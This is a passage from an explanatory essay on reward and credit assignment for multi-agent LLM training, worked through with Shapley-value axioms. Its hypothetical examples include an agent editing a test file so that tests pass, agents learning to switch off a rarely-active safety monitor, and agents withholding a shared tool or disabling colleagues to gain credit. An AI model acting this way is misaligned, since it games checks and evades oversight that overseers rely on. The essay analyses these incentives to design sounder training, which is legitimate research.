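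Equal credit still doesn't guarantee equal influence on those parameters. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) examines a team of language-model agents that solve maths problems and vote on the answer. The standard training loss averaged over responses in a way that held back the solving agents. Scaling each response's loss by the average response length for its role cut the number of training steps needed to reach 90% of the expected improvement from 281 to 136. In a similar comparison, a team with separate parameters for each role took 109 steps.

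### Honest work and exploits

Suppose two agents are assigned to repair a program, and the worth v of a coalition is the number of tests the program passes, out of ten. Agent A repairs faults, which makes five tests pass. Agent B makes the other five pass by editing the test file, without repairing anything. Then v(A) = v(B) = 5 and v(AB) = 10. The two agents are interchangeable in v, so symmetry requires equal credit, and the Shapley value gives each agent 5.

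Dropping symmetry would not help. If A edited the tests and B did the repairs in another run, v would be exactly the same, so any rule that uses only v, symmetric or not, would give the same credits as before. No such rule can give the honest agent more credit than the other in both runs. The problem is how v measures worth, so no axiom about dividing that worth can fix it.

The cheating agent can even receive more credit than the honest one. If B's edit makes all ten tests pass, B's Shapley value is 7.5 and A's is 2.5. Leave-one-out credit gives B 5 and A 0.

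Yang and colleagues add a judge that labels individual messages, but this would not solve the problem either, because the labels only divide an agent's Shapley credit among its messages and leave the total unchanged. A message gets a positive label if it furthers the agent's own contribution to the score, whatever that contribution is, so the message in which B edits the tests would earn B's highest reward.

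### Dividing the work

Symmetric credit might also seem to stop identical agents from specialising, because they receive the same signal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 1 if both taxis choose the same trip and 2 if they choose different trips.

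Under Shapley credit, each taxi would get 1/2 if both chose the same trip and 1 if they chose different ones. The taxis remain interchangeable in v when they make different trips, so symmetry is compatible with dividing the work, and here the credits reward it. But the credits don't indicate which taxi should make which trip. If one taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the other gets an average of 0.75 from either trip.

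Small chance differences can break this tie if the taxis have separate parameters. Once one taxi goes home 60% of the time, the other earns 0.8 on average by going to work and 0.7 by going home, so it learns to go to work. With shared parameters, both taxis shift towards home. Each then earns more by going to work, so training pushes both back to choosing each option half the time. They make 1.5 trips between them on average instead of 2.

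Emmons and colleagues prove that when all agents receive the same payoff, any locally best shared policy is a Nash equilibrium. Retraining one agent alone therefore cannot raise the team's payoff, but changing two agents in different directions sometimes can. In their experiments with random payoffs, between 36% and 60% of the best shared policies could be improved this way, depending on the size of the game.

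Experiments with language models also suggest that shared parameters are the main obstacle. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained agents in a game where some must clean a river so that apples grow for others to eat. All agents received the same team reward. When they shared one adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a fixed model, they drifted towards identical behaviour. When each agent had its own adapter, some became cleaners and others eaters. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a milder effect for a pair of agents that search for information and write answers. Shared parameters did slightly better early in training, but separate ones overtook them.

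A trainer who wants to keep shared parameters can give the agents different inputs. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen had each agent draw a random number at every step, and used the ranks of these numbers to decide which other agents each one attended to. In a game where two agents must choose opposite actions, this raised success from about 50% to 100%. The method favours no agent permanently, because the ranks change at every step. Some outside input of this kind is unavoidable, because Feys proves in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) that no anonymous rule can strictly rank players who are interchangeable in the data. Differences in the agents' surroundings can serve the same purpose as random numbers. *Theory of Scene* (2026) finds that identical language-model agents with the same view tend to choose the same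 target, and improves their coordination by having them work out a division of labour from the scene.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows that the benefit of specialisation depends on how the team reward combines the agents' efforts. If each of two tasks is scored by the largest effort any agent puts into it, two specialists achieve an average score of 1, while two agents that behave identically achieve at most 1/2. If each task is scored by the smallest effort instead, specialists have no advantage.

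There is also an economic case for treating identical agents differently. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 20% if neither of two agents works, 40% if one works and 100% if both do. Work costs an agent 6, and each agent receives a bonus if the project succeeds. An agent that expects the other to work needs a bonus of 10, but one that expects the other to stay idle needs 30. Bonuses slightly above 30 and 10 ensure that both work. If the bonuses are equal, both must exceed 30 to rule out an equilibrium in which neither agent works. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) proves that the best scheme gives every agent a different reward exactly when returns to scale increase, as they do here.

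This result depends on the agents knowing one another's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, show that if bonuses are private, the best scheme gives identical agents identical bonuses. That scheme relies on agents reasoning about what others have been promised, and agents that learn by trial and error may not do this. A trainer who does not have to supply the rewards from a limited budget can give both agents more than 30.

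### Weighted Shapley values

The main way to relax symmetry without giving up the rest of the Shapley value is to assign each agent i a weight ωᵢ. In a unanimity game, the necessary players then share the value in proportion to their weights. Since every game is a sum of unanimity games, this determines the credits in every game:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over S containing i of [ ωᵢ / Σ over j in S of ωⱼ ] × d(S).

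Here d(S) is the dividend of coalition S, its worth minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. In the earlier task, equal credits left one of the two necessary agents unwilling to work. Weights of 7 and 3 produce the unequal split that gets both to work.

*On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) also describes the rule in terms of arrival order. The rule fills a queue from the back, choosing each next agent with probability proportional to its weight, so heavier agents tend to arrive late. Arriving late helps an agent whose contribution grows when others are present, but hurts an agent whose work the others can replace. If either of two agents can do a task worth 10, weights of 7 and 3 give the heavier agent 3 and the lighter one 7.

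*A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) gives a three-player example in which raising one player's weight from 1 to 3 lowers its credit from 2 to 1.8. To fix this, Haeringer inverts the weights wherever a dividend is negative, so that a larger weight always helps. But with weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the same game, the first player's credit becomes −1.05, even though that player never makes any coalition worse off.

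The axioms do not determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on effort, bargaining ability, past experience and the size of the group a player represents. A trainer could use cost, trust or role, but each gives agents something new to manipulate.

- **Cost.** Suppose a task worth 10 needs one unit of computation from each of two agents, the trainer charges them for computation, and the weights equal the computation they use. Each agent can increase its share by using more. In equilibrium each uses 2.5 units, and they still get 5 each, so three units are wasted.
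- **Trust.** A lower weight for a distrusted agent raises its credit if its colleagues can replace it, so it may gain by seeming unreliable. In the example where A and B each account for five tests, weights have no effect at all. The joint dividend is zero, and the cheater gets 5 whatever its weight.
- **Role.** If an orchestrator's weight equals the number of its sub-agents, starting three instead of one raises its share of a task shared with one other agent from 1/2 to 3/4.

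The equilibrium guarantee of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also does not cover weights that respond to behaviour, because it applies to weights fixed in advance. Besner (2018), in *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value*, studies a variant whose weights can depend on the game. This variant agrees with an ordinary weighted Shapley value only on some games.

### Putting conduct into the measure of worth

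A defender of symmetry can reply that the trainer should penalise cheating in v and keep the division rule unchanged. Suppose the evaluator subtracts 8 from the score of every coalition in which B edits the tests, so the new worths are 5 for A, −3 for B and 2 for both. By additivity, the Shapley value of the new game is the old value minus the value of the penalty. A is a null player in the penalty, so B bears all of it, and the credits are 5 for A and −3 for B. The agents are no longer interchangeable, so symmetry does not require equal credit.

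This works only if the evaluator inspects every coalition. If it checks only the full team's result, A and B still score 5 alone and 2 together, so each gets a credit of 1, and the honest agent bears half the penalty for the other's cheating.

The score must also be able to fall low enough to reflect the full penalty. Yang and colleagues keep all scores between 0 and 1. A similar floor at zero here would raise B's worth alone from −3 to 0. The credits would then be 3.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so A would again bear part of the penalty.

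The hardest requirement is detecting the edits. If the evaluator catches only one in ten, a penalty of 8 reduces B's reward by an average of 0.8, leaving 4.2. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to remove B's incentive to edit, and a falsely accused agent would lose just as much. B could also raise its reward by hiding its edits better. A trainer who cannot reliably detect the edits would do better to make the test file read-only. If B still repairs nothing, it then adds nothing to any coalition.

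## The null-player axiom: no credit for agents that add nothing

If agent B cannot edit the test file and still repairs nothing, it is a null player and gets no credit under the null-player axiom. The Shapley value then gives A all 5 points for its repairs, while equal division gives each agent 2.5.

### Null, redundant and destructive agents

An agent can seem to add nothing without being null. For example, a fourth agent could join the team of one checker and two workers. It could be a watcher, which does nothing, or a wiper, which deletes the shared files, so every coalition that includes it is worth 0. The first three rows of the table describe the team with the watcher.

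| Agent | Worth alone | Contribution to the rest of the team | Largest contribution to any coalition | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Each worker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Watcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiper, in place of the watcher | 0 | −1 | 0 | −5/12 |

Only the watcher is null. The checker is useless alone, but the team fails without it. Each worker is useless alone and redundant in the full team, so leave-one-out credit gives it zero, the same as the watcher. But a worker is not null, because it could step in if the other one failed. A clone of a useful agent is not null for the same reason. As *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out, once agents interact, an agent's contribution depends on which others are present. To show that one agent in a team of ten is null, a trainer would have to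 compare results with and without it for all 512 coalitions of the other nine.

In game theory, the wiper is a nullifying player, meaning that any coalition that includes it is worth zero. An agent that switches from watching to wiping loses 5/12 under the Shapley value but only 1/4 under equal division, which was its share of the result it destroyed.

### Equal division as the rule without the axiom

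*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that the axioms for the Shapley value and equal division can differ only in whether null or nullifying players must get zero. Equal division is the only efficient, symmetric and additive rule that gives zero to nullifying players.

This follows because any game can be broken into pieces, each with only one coalition T that has any worth. All other coalitions, including larger ones, are worth 0 in that piece. An agent outside T is nullifying there, so it gets zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever the full team earns in that piece, which is also zero unless T is the full team. Adding up the pieces gives each of the n agents v(N)/n. The same argument with unanimity games, in which the agents outside the necessary group are null, leads to the Shapley value.

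Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the null-player axiom on ethical grounds. They argue that applying it to a society would justify denying the unemployed any share of national income. This objection matters little for training rewards, because no one depends on them for a living. But the weaker axiom they propose, null player neutrality, describes a useful range of rules.

Suppose the team takes on an additional task in which agent i is null. Under the Shapley value, agent i's credit does not change. Null player neutrality allows it to change, but the change may not depend on which coalitions can do the new task, as long as the full team earns the same from it. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v + u) whenever i is null in both w and u, and w(N) = u(N). Together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity extended to multiples of games), this leaves exactly the rules

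φᵢ(v) = α × v(N)/n + (1 − α) × (Shapley value of i),

where α can be any real number. With α = 0.4, the checker gets 0.5, each worker 0.2 and the watcher 0.1. Even a null agent then has a stake in the team's result, much as in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, which mixes shared and individual rewards. With α = −0.2, the watcher gets −0.05, so agents have to earn their place on the team. But this also multiplies every Shapley value by 1.2, including any errors in measuring it.

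### Idle agents under a shared reward

If every agent's reward is the team's full result, an idle agent receives the same reward as the agents that do the work. This alone does not encourage idleness, because useful work still raises the shared reward. But an agent may learn to stay idle if its early attempts to work harm the team's result, or if some other part of the training favours idleness.

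*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the first problem, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's unskilled exploration can disrupt the first agent and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns to solve maths problems. Both agents use the same language model with different prompts, and every turn gets the same reward, based on the final answer. To measure a turn's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the predictions for the next turn changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. The reasoning agent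 often left its turns blank or copied the planning agent.

Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 51.97%, while a single agent trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.08%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training loss, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn of the shorter run counts twice as much. Training therefore favours behaviour that ends the conversation sooner, and runs with blank or copied turns tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues add that short runs also have an advantage when both runs fail, but the same weighting penalises each turn of the shorter run twice as heavily, which should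 put short runs at a disadvantage.

The researchers removed this weighting, rewarded influential turns and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when necessary. The average rose to 58.43%. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, the full method scored 52.34%, compared with 47.85% with the old weighting and 45.31% without the reward for influence. Influence is a risky substitute for contribution, because an agent that misleads its colleague also changes what the colleague writes.

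Idleness can also arise without any training reward. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested how the suggestion of peers affects language models, without letting agents exchange messages. Once there were about two peers, the models stopped reasoning independently and followed the peers.

Low output per agent does not prove that the agents are idle, however. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how efficiency per member falls as groups grow. By its formula, eight debating language models achieve at most 1.3 times as much as one, while the human groups in its comparison achieve between 2.8 and 6.5 times as much as one person. The paper attributes the models' steep decline to redundancy and explicitly does not claim that they loaf. Their answers are highly correlated, so each additional agent mostly repeats what the others have found. Such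 agents would get little or no leave-one-out credit, but they are not null players, because each could still contribute if the others were absent.

Shared rewards do not always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents share one model and one collective reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The training method compares 16 attempts at the same task, each with a time limit. An attempt with idle specialists is likely to get less done in that time and receive a lower reward than the others, which creates an incentive to keep specialists busy.

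Another approach is to penalize every agent if the task fails. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) combines this penalty with a shared reward and a bonus for cooperation. In its model, the only equilibrium has all agents contributing. The trainer does not need to identify the idle agent, but agents that did their part receive the same penalty.

### Paying an orchestrator to start sub-agents

An orchestrator can create null players itself. Kimi K2.5, a language model from Moonshot, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, training changes only the orchestrator and leaves the sub-agents fixed. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot chose this design because training all the agents together is unstable and makes credit hard to assign.

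Orchestrators in training often fall into what Kimi calls serial collapse, in which they stop using sub-agents and work through the task with a single agent. To prevent this, Kimi uses a reward with three terms:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. On its own, it would also reward starting many sub-agents without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which Kimi calls spurious parallelism. The second term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. Kimi reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only r_perf counts in the end.

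If r_perf defines the worth of each coalition, an idle sub-agent is a null player, but the first term rewards the orchestrator for starting it. With a bonus of 0.01 per sub-agent, an orchestrator that gets 1 for doing the task itself can get 1.2 by also starting 20 idle sub-agents. The completion term helps if they leave their subtasks unfinished. But a sub-agent whose only subtask is to repeat the question will complete it every time and still contribute nothing.

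Once both weights reach zero, idle sub-agents no longer earn any reward, but they may not be penalized either. Kimi measures running time in critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If one sub-agent works for ten steps, nine others that stop after one step in the same stage add nothing to the count. Kimi notes that starting more sub-agents improves this measure only if it shortens the longest chain of work. But the measure gives the orchestrator no reason to stop starting useless ones, which a small penalty for each sub-agent's computation would provide.

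Many of Kimi's sub-agents evidently do useful work, since its developers report that they make it up to 4.5 times faster. But the number of sub-agents is a poor guide to their usefulness. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 also ranked ninth in average accuracy. The benchmark did not let orchestrators do any of the work themselves and used other models as sub-agents, so it may understate what Kimi K2.5 can do with the sub-agents it trained with.

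Avalon-M1's training contains a similar incentive. It penalises an organisation for each specialist it could have hired but did not, and hiring an idle specialist avoids the penalty just as hiring a useful one does. In some cases the extra specialists seem to lower the score, which would make them worse than null players. Organisations scored 45.2% on a set of olympiad proofs with up to four specialists and 39.0% with up to eight. On a set of hard programming tasks, they scored 35.3% with up to two and 23.5% with up to eight.

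A trainer who needs a bonus for parallel work could apply the null-player axiom to the bonus by counting only sub-agents that improve the result of at least one coalition. Checking all 100 sub-agents after every run would take a lot of compute, but the trainer could check a random sample.

### A monitor that rarely has anything to do

Any such check can miss agents whose work matters only rarely. Suppose a safety monitor prevents a loss of 1,000 that would otherwise occur with probability 0.001 in each episode (one run of the team). The monitor contributes an average of 1 per episode to the full team. But the probability that 64 episodes include no such incident is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%. In that case the team does equally well with and without the monitor, so the monitor looks just like the watcher. If the sample includes one incident, the monitor's estimated contribution is 1,000/64, or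 about 15.6, which is far too high.

The monitor is usually null in a game built from 64 sampled episodes, even though it is not null in the expected game, where each coalition's worth is averaged over all possible episodes. Applying the axiom to the sample does no lasting harm if the rule is additive and the trainer averages the credits over many samples, because the rare large credits make up for the many zeros. But a trainer who removed every agent with no measured contribution in a single sample would remove the monitor 94% of the time. The trainer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

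Averaging also fails if the trainer normalises the rewards, commonly by subtracting the mean reward of a group of episodes and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that running the monitor lowers the reward by 0.1, and that the team runs it in 32 of a group's 64 episodes. If no incident occurs, the rewards differ only by that 0.1, which normalisation inflates to 2 standard deviations in favour of switching the monitor off. If one incident occurs while the monitor is off, the average difference in favour of switching it on is only about 0.25 standard deviations, and it would be about the same if the incident lowered the reward by a million. Only about 3% of groups include such an incident. The team would therefore learn to switch off a monitor that raises the average reward by 0.9 per episode, even after the 0.1 is subtracted.

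The trainer can measure the monitor's contribution better by staging incidents. If the monitor prevents the loss in 60 of 64 staged incidents, its estimated contribution is 0.001 × 60/64 × 1,000, or about 0.94 per episode. The trainer must also estimate how often real incidents occur, and the staged incidents must resemble real ones.

### What replaces the missing agent

Whether an agent adds nothing depends on what the trainer puts in its place, even with unlimited episodes. Suppose a planner always writes the same good plan, and a solver that reads it succeeds 90% of the time. The trainer replaces the plan and runs the solver again.

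| Replacement for the plan | Solver's success rate | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| A blank message | 40% | 0.5 |
| A fixed default plan | 70% | 0.2 |
| A new message from the same planner | 90% | 0 |

Replacing the planner's message with a blank one measures what the planner's presence is worth. Replacing it with the default plan measures the planner's advantage over a simple substitute, and replacing it with a new message from the same planner measures whether this message was better than its usual ones. The zero in the last row is a reasonable training signal, since the planner did no better or worse than usual, but it would be a bad reason to remove the planner.

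In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the last kind of comparison. They return to the point where an agent wrote a message, sample several alternative messages from the same agent, and run the rest of the team after each one. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average result of the others. They prove that this estimate is unbiased if the record of the run includes everything that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works on training teams of language models and related topics, and found no other method that explicitly estimates credit for individual messages in this way.

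Chen and colleagues also show how a blank message distorts this comparison. Unless no later agent reads the message, the blank shifts the credit of all the alternatives at that point by the same amount, and more runs do not reduce the shift. The ranking of the alternatives stays the same, but comparisons between agents become unreliable. A blank can also make an idle agent look useful. Suppose the solver succeeds 70% of the time when the planner writes only "OK", but 60% of the time when it finds a blank where it expects a message. The planner then receives a credit of 0.1 for writing "OK".

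Deleting the plan from a finished run without rerunning the solver can cause the opposite error. The solver's recorded answer already uses the plan, so the score does not change and the planner looks null.

### How null agents get a non-zero signal

Estimates of an agent's contribution also contain random error. Suppose a team succeeds half the time regardless of what one agent does. If the trainer compares one run that includes the agent with one that does not, half the time the results will differ and the agent will get a credit of 1 or −1 instead of 0. These errors cancel out on average, but they make training noisier. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the noise by using the same random numbers in the actual run and the comparison run. An agent that has no effect on anything then gets exactly zero. This works only if the agents' tools also give the same results in both runs.

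Chen and colleagues measured how large the problem can be. They drew four alternatives for a team's opening message, ran each four times, and checked whether two halves of the data ranked the alternatives in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the opening message mattered less in longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, the true differences between alternatives had a standard deviation of about 0.05, on a scale where success counts as 1, compared with about 0.26 for the random error in each credit.

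Normalisation makes this worse. If an agent's messages make no difference, its credits are all noise, and dividing them by their own standard deviation makes that noise as strong as the signal for an agent whose work is essential. Subtracting an average also moves credits of zero away from zero. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rescale their influence scores and then standardise them across runs. A turn with no influence would get −1.22 if the scores for three turns were 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but +1.22 if they were −0.4, −0.2 and 0.

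A negative signal may usefully encourage an agent to work when it should be working. But it also penalises a monitor for staying silent when nothing is wrong, which could teach it to raise false alarms. A trainer can measure how much of this error a training method produces by adding an agent whose messages nobody reads. That agent is null by construction, so any credit it receives is an error.

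## Monotonicity: more credit for larger contributions, and the incentive to weaken others

The null-player axiom sets an agent's credit only when the agent adds nothing. For agents that do add something, monotonicity axioms specify when an agent's credit in one game must be at least as high as in another.

### Three axioms

- Aggregate monotonicity: if only the full team's worth v(N) rises, no player's credit falls.
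- Coalitional monotonicity: if only the worth of one coalition rises, no member of that coalition loses credit.
- Strong monotonicity: if none of a player's marginal contributions falls, its credit does not fall.

Each axiom implies the one above it. Aggregate monotonicity is coalitional monotonicity applied to the full team. When only the worth of a coalition T rises, each member of T adds more to the rest of T and the same as before to every other coalition, so its credit cannot fall under strong monotonicity.

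Equal division satisfies coalitional monotonicity but not strong monotonicity. Suppose two agents each produce 1 and the team's output is the sum. If agent 2 stops working, agent 1 contributes as much as before, but its equal share drops from 1 to 1/2. Basteck and Huettner note that the nucleolus fails even aggregate monotonicity. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) shows that with four or more players, no rule for selecting divisions from the core is coalitionally monotonic.

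Multi-agent learning researchers also use "monotonic" for an unrelated idea. In monotonic value factorisation, each agent scores each of its own actions, and a network combines the agents' scores into a prediction of the team's return. The prediction must never fall when one agent's score rises, so the team reaches the highest predicted return when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action. This constraint restricts which returns the network can represent, and involves no axiom about dividing them among the agents. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents earn 8 if both choose their first action, 0 if both choose their second, and −12 if they choose differently. Agent 2's better action depends on agent 1's choice, so no fixed ranking of agent 2's actions fits, and a monotonic network cannot represent these returns.

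### Young's theorem

*Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) contains the final published version of the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a short proof that connects any game to one in which all players are interchangeable. In this three-player example, every player is worth 0 alone.

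| Game | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Any rule that satisfies the three axioms must give each player 1 in z, because the players are interchangeable there. Player 3 makes the same marginal contributions in w as in z. It adds 0 alone, 2 to either of the others, and 1 to both. Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, therefore gives player 3 a credit of 1 in w as well. That leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable in w and get 1.5 each. Player 2 makes the same contributions in v as in w, so it also gets 1.5 in v, which is its Shapley value. Similar reasoning gives player 1 a credit of 1 and player 3 a credit of 0.5 in v.

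The proof only compares a game with changed versions of itself, which is closer to what happens during training than adding two games together. Young recommends the Shapley value specifically for applications in which the game changes. The null-player axiom also becomes unnecessary, because a null player makes the same contributions as in a game where every coalition is worth 0, and efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero in that game.

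Pintér proves that the theorem still holds if the rule has to cover only one of three classes of games: those in which no agent ever does harm, those in which agents are never complements, or those in which they are never substitutes. Considering only teams of one of these kinds therefore doesn't give a trainer any other rules that satisfy the theorem's axioms.

Dropping the efficiency requirement allows more credit rules to be strongly monotonic. Every semivalue, including the raw Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit, is strongly monotonic because it averages an agent's marginal contributions with weights that are never negative. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) uses Shapley and Banzhaf values to measure how much each of several axioms contributes to a conflict among them, and notes that both depend only on marginal contributions.

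### Becoming more useful

Suppose two agents can earn 4 each if they work alone and a total of 10 if they work together, so v(1) = v(2) = 4 and v(12) = 10. The Shapley value gives each of them 5. If agent 1 improves and contributes 2 more both alone and in the team, its credit rises to 7 and agent 2's stays at 5.

Under strong monotonicity, an agent never loses credit when it becomes more useful to every coalition. Basteck and Huettner add that this deters individual players from deliberately underperforming. In training, a rule without this property could teach an agent to hide or abandon a skill.

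The guarantee does not cover an agent that becomes more useful to some coalitions and less useful to others. Suppose agent 1 specialises, so that it can no longer earn anything alone but the team earns 12 instead of 10. Agent 1's Shapley value falls from 5 to 4, while agent 2's rises from 5 to 8 even though agent 2 did not change. Leave-one-out credit would instead raise agent 1's credit from 6 to 8.

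### Making others less useful

An agent's marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) rises if the coalition does better with the agent, but also if it does worse without the agent. Strong monotonicity treats the two changes alike, so a rule that satisfies it cannot reduce an agent's credit for damaging what the others can do without it.

Suppose the two agents rely on a script that both can run. Agent 1 moves the script into its private workspace and runs it whenever agent 2 asks. The team still earns 10, but agent 2 would now earn 0 working alone. Agent 1's Shapley value rises to ½ × (4 + 10 − 0) = 7, the same credit it would have earned by improving its work. Agent 2's falls to 3.

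Most other rules reward the same act. The last two columns of the table cover the earlier team of one checker and two workers, where the first worker disables the second.

| Rule | Agent 1 shares the script | Agent 1 withholds it | First worker has a capable colleague | First worker disables its colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 7 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 5 | 7 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
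| Leave-one-out credit | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Nucleolus | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal division | 5 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With two agents, the Shapley value, the raw Banzhaf value and the nucleolus are equal, because each gives an agent its solo worth plus half of what cooperation adds. They differ in the three-agent team, but the first worker gains under all of them.

Yang and colleagues count on efficiency and symmetry to discourage such suppression, but agent 1 gains 40% here, and agent 2's loss goes to agent 1 because of efficiency. Basteck and Huettner's immunity result doesn't apply, because withholding the script changes what an outsider can do alone.

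Agent 1 can gain by withholding the script even if this harms the team. Its Shapley value rises by half the difference between the drop in agent 2's solo result and the drop in the team's result. Agent 2's solo result drops by 4, so agent 1 gains as long as the team's result, originally 10, stays above 6.

The incentive also grows with the size of the team. To compute agent i's credit, the Shapley formula subtracts the worth of each coalition S without agent i, multiplied by a weight of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. These weights add up to 1, including the weight of 1/n on the empty coalition, which is always worth 0. If agent i reduces the worth of every nonempty coalition without it by δ, and doesn't change the worth of any coalition that includes it, its credit therefore rises by δ × (n − 1)/n. That is 0.5δ in a team of two and 0.9δ in a team of ten.

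### Why efficient rules share the problem

Suppose a coalition T, smaller than the full team, becomes more capable and nothing else changes. Under coalitional monotonicity, no member of T loses credit. The credits still add up to v(N), so if any agent's credit changes, some agent outside T must lose. That agent would benefit from undoing the improvement.

An efficient and coalitionally monotonic rule can avoid rewarding agents for weakening others only if its credits depend on v(N) alone. If the rule is also symmetric, it must divide v(N) equally, because it assigns the same credits as in a game with the same v(N) and interchangeable agents. So a trainer who wants efficiency, symmetry and coalitional monotonicity must either divide credit equally or reward agents for weakening others.

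A compromise that null player neutrality allows is to mix the Shapley value with equal division, giving equal division a weight of α. Basteck and Huettner describe an axiom that such mixtures satisfy for any α from 0 to 1, which says that an agent's credit does not fall if neither v(N) nor any of its marginal contributions falls. Except with two players, no other efficient and symmetric rule satisfies it. In the script example, the mixture reduces agent 1's gain from 2 to 2(1 − α). With α = 0.4, agent 1 benefits from withholding the script only if this reduces v(N) by less than 2.4, instead of 4. The drawback is that idle agents also get a share.

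A trainer that drops the efficiency axiom could credit each agent with its solo worth v({i}). This is the only semivalue that never rewards weakening others, because every other semivalue subtracts some of what a non-empty coalition can do without the agent. But it would give the checker no credit, since the checker is useless alone.

### Blocking a third agent's partner

Economists have studied similar behaviour between firms. In *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, Segal (2000) considers an exclusive contract under which player A can contribute only once player B has arrived. Under rules like the Shapley value, this contract is profitable for the pair if A complements the remaining players when B is absent.

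Suppose three agents are worth 0 alone, 6 in any pair and 12 together, so each has a Shapley value of 4. Agent 2 then refuses to work unless agent 1 is present, so agents 2 and 3 are worth 0 as a pair. The credits become 6, 3 and 3. Agents 1 and 2 together gain 1, agent 3 loses 1, and the team still earns 12.

Agent 2's own credit falls by 1, so it has no reason to agree if that credit is its only reward. But if one model plays both agents and the trainer adds up their rewards, training would favour the arrangement. Agent 1 would have an even stronger incentive to impose it unilaterally, because its own credit rises by 2.

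### A baseline the agent cannot influence

A trainer could avoid the problem by always basing agent 1's credit on the 4 that agent 2 could earn before the script disappeared. Agent 1 then gets 5 whether or not it withholds the script. If it does, agent 2's credit still falls to 3 because its actual solo worth is 0. The credits add up to 8 instead of 10, so this fix violates efficiency, as the general argument implies it must.

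We can see why this works in policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probability π(a) of each action a in proportion to the reward it earns. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the expected adjustment by −Σ b ∇π(a), where the sum is over the actions and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. If b is the same for every action, this equals −b ∇Σ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

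*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* proves a version of this for teams in which a router chooses one agent's output. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output leaves the expected training signal the same as under the shared reward, so this form of credit can help only by reducing noise. In an experiment with nine agents, agents trained with it learned faster than those trained on the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. Rewarding only the chosen agent biases training, and the bias equals the reward that the agent takes from its competitors.

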